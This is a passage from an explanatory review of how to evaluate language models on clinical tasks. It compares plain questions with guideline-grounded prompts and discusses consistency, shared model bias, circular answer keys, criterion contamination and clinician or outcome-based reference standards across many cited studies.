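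Merging the two answers would make the system look more consistent, but would hide cases like that of the 66-year-old woman whom nobody had asked about back pain.

These figures may overstate how well independently written prompts agree, because Murin used an automatic procedure to revise the questionnaire where it kept disagreeing with the other two prompts. Random variation could instead make the figures understate agreement. Murin ruled out random sampling as a cause of the disagreements by setting the temperature to zero, but does not report running an identical prompt more than once. Suzuki's results suggest that some of the apparent effect of wording could be ordinary variation between runs.

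Adding a line with no clinical content can also change a model's answers. In the dental study, Güngör Us and colleagues asked four models 26 yes-or-no questions about a guideline, with and without the line "You are an experienced endodontist" (a specialist in the inside of the tooth). With the line, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered "no" to 10.2% of the questions whose correct answer was "yes", up from 3.7%. Its rate of wrong "yes" answers stayed at 1.6%. DeepSeek-V3's rate of wrong "yes" answers fell from 10.3% to 6.3%, and with the line it never wrongly answered "no". GPT-5's rate of wrong "yes" answers was about 15% with or without the line.

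None of these changes was statistically significant, so they may not recur. The prompts contained no guideline text, so the study tested the effect of giving a model a role rather than written criteria. Its repeated sessions compared average accuracy over three days, which is a looser measure of consistency than agreement between identical runs. Average accuracy didn't change significantly, but it could stay level even if a model got different questions wrong each day.

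### Switching to another model

Changing the model can affect the answers more than rewording the prompt. The models Murin tested also chose each patient's main reason for admission from 47 options. Rewording the prompt changed GPT-5.4's choice for about one patient in eight, while switching between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano with the same prompt changed it for nearly half. A clinic that updates its model should therefore repeat its tests, even if it keeps the same prompt.

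The ovarian ultrasound study suggests that written criteria can make models agree more often. Without the O-RADS rules, the most and least accurate models were 27 percentage points apart in accuracy, so they must have disagreed on at least 27% of the masses. With the rules, the most accurate model misgraded 4.1% of the masses and the least accurate 17.4%. Two models can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so these two disagreed on at most 21.5%.

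Agreement between models can also come from a shared bias. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* used 30 invented cases in which an American guideline conflicted with one from elsewhere. When the prompt named no guideline, the American GPT-o3, the French Mistral Large and the Chinese DeepSeek R1 each followed the American advice in 27 cases. The results were similar a day later, and in French the models followed the American advice in 24 to 26 cases. All three models could therefore agree on a scan for a patient in a French hospital that is wrong by French standards.

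When the prompt named a non-American guideline, the models followed it in only 30% to 37% of cases. When the researchers attached the full text, the models followed it in 80% to 90% of cases. The written criteria were valuable here because they moved the models away from an answer they had consistently agreed on.

### Similar patients

None of these studies tests whether a model treats similar patients alike. The neuroradiology study cites reviews of the wider literature in which 93.7% of the evaluated studies found gender bias and 90.9% found racial or ethnic bias. These figures don't show how often models gave biased answers or whether written criteria reduce bias.

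A researcher could test this by changing details that the criteria don't use and running each version several times. In the case of the man with the broken ankle, they could change the wife to a husband, or the evening of cards to an evening of football. Criteria might help by directing the model to the symptoms, but they can't ensure it interprets the same words the same way when a different kind of person writes them.

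A fixed count can also treat people with the same illness differently because one of them writes more. If someone has seven symptoms and mentions each one half the time, and the mentions are independent, only about 23% of their posts would meet a rule that requires five. Two of their posts would get different answers about 35% of the time (2 × 0.23 × 0.77), even if the model read both perfectly. Applying the rule in code would give the same answer each time for the same post, but it wouldn't make the answers for different posts agree.

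### Repeating the same mistake

A model can repeat the same wrong answer. Given labelled examples, ChatGPT 4o put 93.8% of the eye referrals in the same category in all three runs. Its least accurate run was right on 73.9%, so at most 73.9% of referrals were categorised correctly every time. Therefore, at least 93.8 − 73.9 = 19.9% of the referrals, or about 760 patients, got the same wrong category three times. A majority vote over the three runs wouldn't have corrected any of these errors.

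Rewording the question may not expose such errors either. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) gave five small models 200 medical exam questions, each in five versions. Gemma 2 was the most consistent model but the least accurate, and it gave the same wrong answer to all five versions of 77 questions.

A fixed rule can cause the same problem in a guideline-based system. Chen's rule will rate the writer who doesn't want to wake up tomorrow as mild every time the model marks the same two symptoms. If the answers varied, someone might notice and read the post. A clinic that uses a fixed count could still get some warning by comparing the symptom marks between runs as well as the final label. For the man with the broken ankle, if one run marked guilt as present and another didn't, a reviewer would know which exclusion to check.

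## What should count as the right answer?

An answer can be judged right or wrong only against a reference standard, and the choice of standard affects which prompt looks better. For the man with the broken ankle, the answer under the written criteria is no, because he has only four of the nine symptoms. A psychiatrist who met him might notice that he also moves and speaks slowly, and say yes. A treatment guideline might recommend another appointment with or without a diagnosis. If he felt well again without treatment soon after the cast came off, anyone who had followed him up might doubt that he had ever been depressed.

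| Reference standard | Prompt it tends to favour | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Labels made by following written criteria | Guideline-grounded | The prompt can contain the definitions and exclusions that the labellers used |
| The guideline's recommendation | Guideline-grounded (or code) | The prompt or program can contain the rule that produced the answer |
| Clinicians' judgement | Either | Clinicians may follow the guideline, depart from it, or weigh details it leaves out |
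| What later happened to the patient | Neither by design | Nobody wrote the answer, so no prompt can contain the rule behind it |

The three views differ partly on which of these matters. Someone who wants a model to apply a definition will put the definition in the prompt or in code, and score the result against it. Someone who asks the model directly often wants something closer to a good doctor's opinion.

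The choice of answer key can change a score a lot. The rule executor that Lu and colleagues built chose the same lung cancer scenario as the treating doctor for 79.9% of patients. It would have scored 100%, however bad the rules were, if the answer key had come from the coded rules instead.

### Tests built from the rule

*MedGUIDE* has some of this circularity, because its answer key came from the same decision tree that appears in the guideline-grounded prompt. The typical gain of about 15 percentage points therefore measures how much models benefit from seeing the rule behind the key, not whether their choices were better for patients.

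A bare question can also reveal the answer. In one published example, a man's leukaemia has returned, and the case description includes a plan to give six cycles of arsenic trioxide as consolidation therapy. The question then asks for the appropriate consolidation therapy, and the correct option is arsenic trioxide. A model could get this right without the tree or any knowledge of leukaemia, so questions like this make the tree look less useful than it is.

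*MentalBench* applies a similar method to psychiatry. Its researchers worked with a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist to turn the DSM-5 criteria into a network of symptoms, thresholds, durations and rules for telling disorders apart. They drew each patient's profile from this network and had language models write it up as a case. The network also supplied the correct diagnosis and the wrong options. To make a case with two correct diagnoses, they left out the fact that distinguishes the two in the network. A prompt that included the network would therefore contain nearly everything needed to reconstruct the answer key.

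A circular test still measures whether a model can apply a rule, which isn't trivial because the model has to recognise each symptom in the patient's words. When *MentalBench* used fragmentary first-person accounts instead of clinical summaries, accuracy fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and 3.7 points for larger ones. Such a test can also fairly compare two ways of applying the same rule, such as a prompt and a program, provided both have the complete rule.

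Even an answer key built from criteria can depart from them. The first-person accounts in *MentalBench* are designed to give too little information to meet the DSM-5 thresholds, yet the correct answer is still the disorder the researchers started from. A model that applied the thresholds strictly couldn't justify any of the four diagnoses offered. People who label real records can also depart from a written definition. Palacios and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch between their model and the specialists to the specialists' stricter threshold for "managed" diarrhoea. In such cases, a prompt with the exact written definition loses some of its advantage.

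### Interviews that contain the answers

Relying on the patient's words can be circular too. Li, Hussain and colleagues tested this in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, with 110 people recruited at a university. Each person first gave a life history interview about their studies, relationships, habits, health and future. The interviewer then asked ten yes-or-no questions based on the DSM-5 criteria for depression, and the answers became the reference standard.

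Three models estimated each person's symptoms from one of the two transcripts. The table shows how closely their estimates correlated with the depression score from the ten questions and with the score from a PHQ-9 questionnaire that participants filled in themselves. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship.

| Model | Ten questions, from the depression interview | Ten questions, from the life history | PHQ-9, from the depression interview | PHQ-9, from the life history |
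|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The models looked far more accurate when they read the answers to the questions that defined the outcome. When GPT-4 Turbo read the depression interview, 90% of the symptoms it marked present were correct, and it found 88% of the symptoms in the answer key. When it read the life history, the figures were 37% and 40%. But the depression interview gave the models almost no advantage in predicting PHQ-9 scores.

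Psychologists call this criterion contamination. The outcome comes partly from the information that the model uses to predict it. A person who says yes when asked about poor sleep has supplied both the text and its label, so the model has little to infer. Li and colleagues therefore treat the first column as a test of reliability, or how well a model can act as a second scorer of the same interview. They treat the life history as a test of validity, or whether the model can detect depression in other speech.

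Inflation explains only part of the gap. The life history interview didn't cover every symptom, so a model could read it correctly and still get an item wrong. One person described healthy eating in the interview, then reported a change in appetite when asked directly. The PHQ-9 is also an imperfect standard. It correlated at only 0.58 with the score from the ten questions, not much higher than its correlation with the models' estimates.

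Both conditions used a detailed prompt about the DSM-5 symptoms, so the study doesn't compare the two kinds of prompt. It does suggest that a symptom-by-symptom prompt will look best on transcripts in which an interviewer asked about each symptom. A clinic using a model on ordinary conversations should expect performance closer to the life history results.

### Where the DepSeverity labels came from

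A label that sounds clinical may have little to do with clinical criteria. Chen found that all 3,530 DepSeverity posts left after removing duplicates appear word for word in Dreaddit, a dataset about stress. They come from Reddit communities about subjects such as anxiety, relationships, domestic violence and homelessness. None of the communities is about depression, and only three of the 56 posts labelled severe in the test set mention self-harm.

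Chen then tried to predict the severity labels from features supplied with the stress dataset, such as the source community, the original stress label, the number of votes and counts of certain kinds of words. A simple statistical model using these features reached a weighted kappa of 0.404, about the same as the large models achieved with criteria extraction and fixed thresholds. Without any features from the post's text, it still reached 0.333, more than any of the three language models did with a direct question. That comparison is uneven because the statistical model was trained on labelled posts, but a good measure of depression shouldn't be this easy to predict without reading what the person wrote.

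Chen labelled 100 of the posts by hand, using clinical criteria and without seeing the original labels. Chen's labels agreed with the originals at a weighted kappa of only 0.199, while the best model reached 0.485 on the same posts. Chen saw no depressive content in 13 of the 25 posts labelled severe. The models may have picked up habits of the original labellers that clinical criteria don't describe. But Chen isn't a clinician and used a new rubric, and the original instructions aren't available, so the low agreement could also come from noisy labels or different criteria.

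DepSign is a better test of judgements about depression. Its posts come from mental health communities, including one for depression, and two experts labelled them using written guidelines, agreeing with a kappa of 0.686. Chen's own labels reached 0.416 there, about the same as the large models. Symptom counts also missed most of the severe posts on DepSign, so that finding doesn't depend on DepSeverity.

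### Clinicians as the standard

Clinicians can provide a more independent standard if they answer without seeing the model's prompt or output. Perlis, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) used such a standard to compare both kinds of prompt in *Clinical decision support for bipolar depression using large language models*. Three specialists read 50 patient descriptions and ranked the five best and five worst drugs to try next. GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, ranked five drugs for each patient, with or without an excerpt from a US Veterans Administration guideline. The researchers repeated each case 20 times, varying the patient's race and gender.

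The model's first choice matched the specialists' best drug in 50.8% of answers with the guideline and 23.4% without it. Community clinicians matched it in about 23% of cases. However, the guideline didn't reduce the share of answers that included at least one drug a specialist considered poor or unsafe, which was 12.0% with the guideline and 10.8% without. Answers without the guideline suggested such drugs 140 times, compared with 120 times with it, because some included two.

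These specialists agreed poorly with one another (kappa 0.10 to 0.22), so their rankings were an uncertain standard. One had also helped write guidelines, although excluding that person's rankings gave similar results. Still, the gain is harder to dismiss as circular than the one on *MedGUIDE*, because the specialists chose the drugs themselves instead of taking them from a decision tree.

Irankhah, Salehzehi and Hosseini (2026), in *RAG-TRACE*, found no clear benefit from giving models written criteria for reports on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They compared the reports with human-checked labels for 1,083 patients. Under matched instructions, GPT-4.1-mini identified 67 of the 107 patients with hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle, whether or not the prompt included retrieved criteria. It gave a diagnosis that wasn't in the labels in 21.2% of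 reports without criteria and 22.1% with them, a difference that could be chance. But adding criteria raised the share of reports that used a criterion the measurements contradicted or couldn't test from 17.4% to 31.1%. In a separate comparison, criteria reduced wrong diagnoses for Qwen3-14B but increased them for Gemma 3 12B.

This was a weak test of clinical guidelines. Of the 47 entries in the criteria library, 33 had no numerical check, including entries about blood potassium and the speed of the ECG paper. The instructions also restricted the model to diagnoses that a separate program had rated likely, so the criteria could do little to improve its diagnoses.

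The ECG study also shows how much two standards can differ. In 204 cases, GPT-4.1-mini applied a criterion that the patient's measurements supported, but cardiologists had recorded the matching finding in only 27.5% of them. A patient can meet one numerical threshold without having the condition it helps to diagnose.

#### Who does the grading

The prompt can influence how clinicians grade finished answers. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, experts could recognise the answers that used retrieved guidelines, so the grading wasn't blind. The researchers relied more on automatic measures, such as whether an answer cited a passage that a reader could find. The share of answers that did so rose from 0% without retrieval to between 51% and 89% with it, but this measure favours retrieval by design, since a model without the passages has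 nothing to cite.

Using a model as the judge can be circular in another way. In *Guideline‐augmented prompting improves comparative preference and response consistency*, Széll, Yu and colleagues gave guideline information both to the models answering questions about anaesthesia and to the model judging the answers. The judge may have preferred some answers because they resembled its own instructions, and the researchers call for checks against independent human judgement.

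The judge's instructions can also make agreement easier. When a guideline advises against an action, the judge that Tan and colleagues used could count a reply as following the guideline as long as it didn't recommend the action. A reply that never mentioned a dangerous drug could therefore get the same credit as one that warned against it.

Doctors' scoring criteria can also reward answers for using a guideline. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models 319 questions about guideline recommendations, and each model got at least 311 right. When the models had to find the problem in a real laboratory report and apply the evidence, they earned 18% to 45% of the points. Some of those points were for naming a source, which is much easier with the guideline in the prompt. The doctors who checked the grading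 agreed least on whether an answer had applied the evidence properly.

### When the rule is the right target

For some jobs, the user needs answers that agree with the written rule. In the infection study by Alzyood and colleagues, one patient's bacterial count was too low to meet the official definition. A doctor might reasonably treat that patient anyway, but a hospital that counted the case in its official infection rate could no longer compare that rate fairly with other hospitals' rates.

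The same applies to eligibility. If a trial of a depression treatment admits only people with at least five symptoms, the man with the broken ankle doesn't qualify, however much he might benefit. In medical coding, two people who read the same record should assign the same code. An audit checks whether care followed the guideline, so it should flag a doctor who departed from it even for a good reason, which a person can then review. For all these jobs, it is fair to supply the rule in the prompt, because the real system would have it too. The test still needs realistic records, since invented cases often state every relevant fact clearly.

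Treatment advice is different because it is meant to help the patient. Agreement with guidelines can still be a reasonable substitute for patient outcomes when those aren't available. *CancerGUIDE* (2025) cites studies that link cancer treatment that follows guidelines to better outcomes, including longer survival. That link may exaggerate the benefit of following guidelines if frail patients are both less likely to receive the standard treatment and more likely to die.

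Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that medical AI relies too heavily on guidelines and expert opinion as the truth about treatment. If the answer key contains only what experts already believe, a model that finds a better treatment gets a lower score. They want researchers to train and test models on what happened to patients, and hope that AI will eventually help write guidelines as well as follow them. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026), which trains models to follow guidelines, also cautions that agreement with a guideline doesn't establish clinical safety.

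### What happened to the patients

No study appears to have compared how question-based and guideline-grounded prompts affect patients' health. The closest, *Prediction of 12-Week Remission in Patients With Depressive Disorder* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026), used the records of 390 people taking one antidepressant to test whether models could predict who would be in remission after 12 weeks.

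The best result came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet when the prompt included a summary of published research on what predicts remission, which is not a clinical guideline. It correctly identified 72% of the people who reached remission and 62% of those who didn't, an average of 67%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Predicting an outcome is also different from giving good advice. The records show how each person did on the drug they took, but not how they would have done on another. If a model recommends a different drug, nobody can look up whether that would have worked better.

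A randomised trial could answer this, and Perlis and colleagues suggest one for their guideline-prompted model. To compare the two kinds of prompt, the trial would also need a group of clinicians who used the same model without the guideline. It would have to measure both which drugs patients received and whether they recovered.
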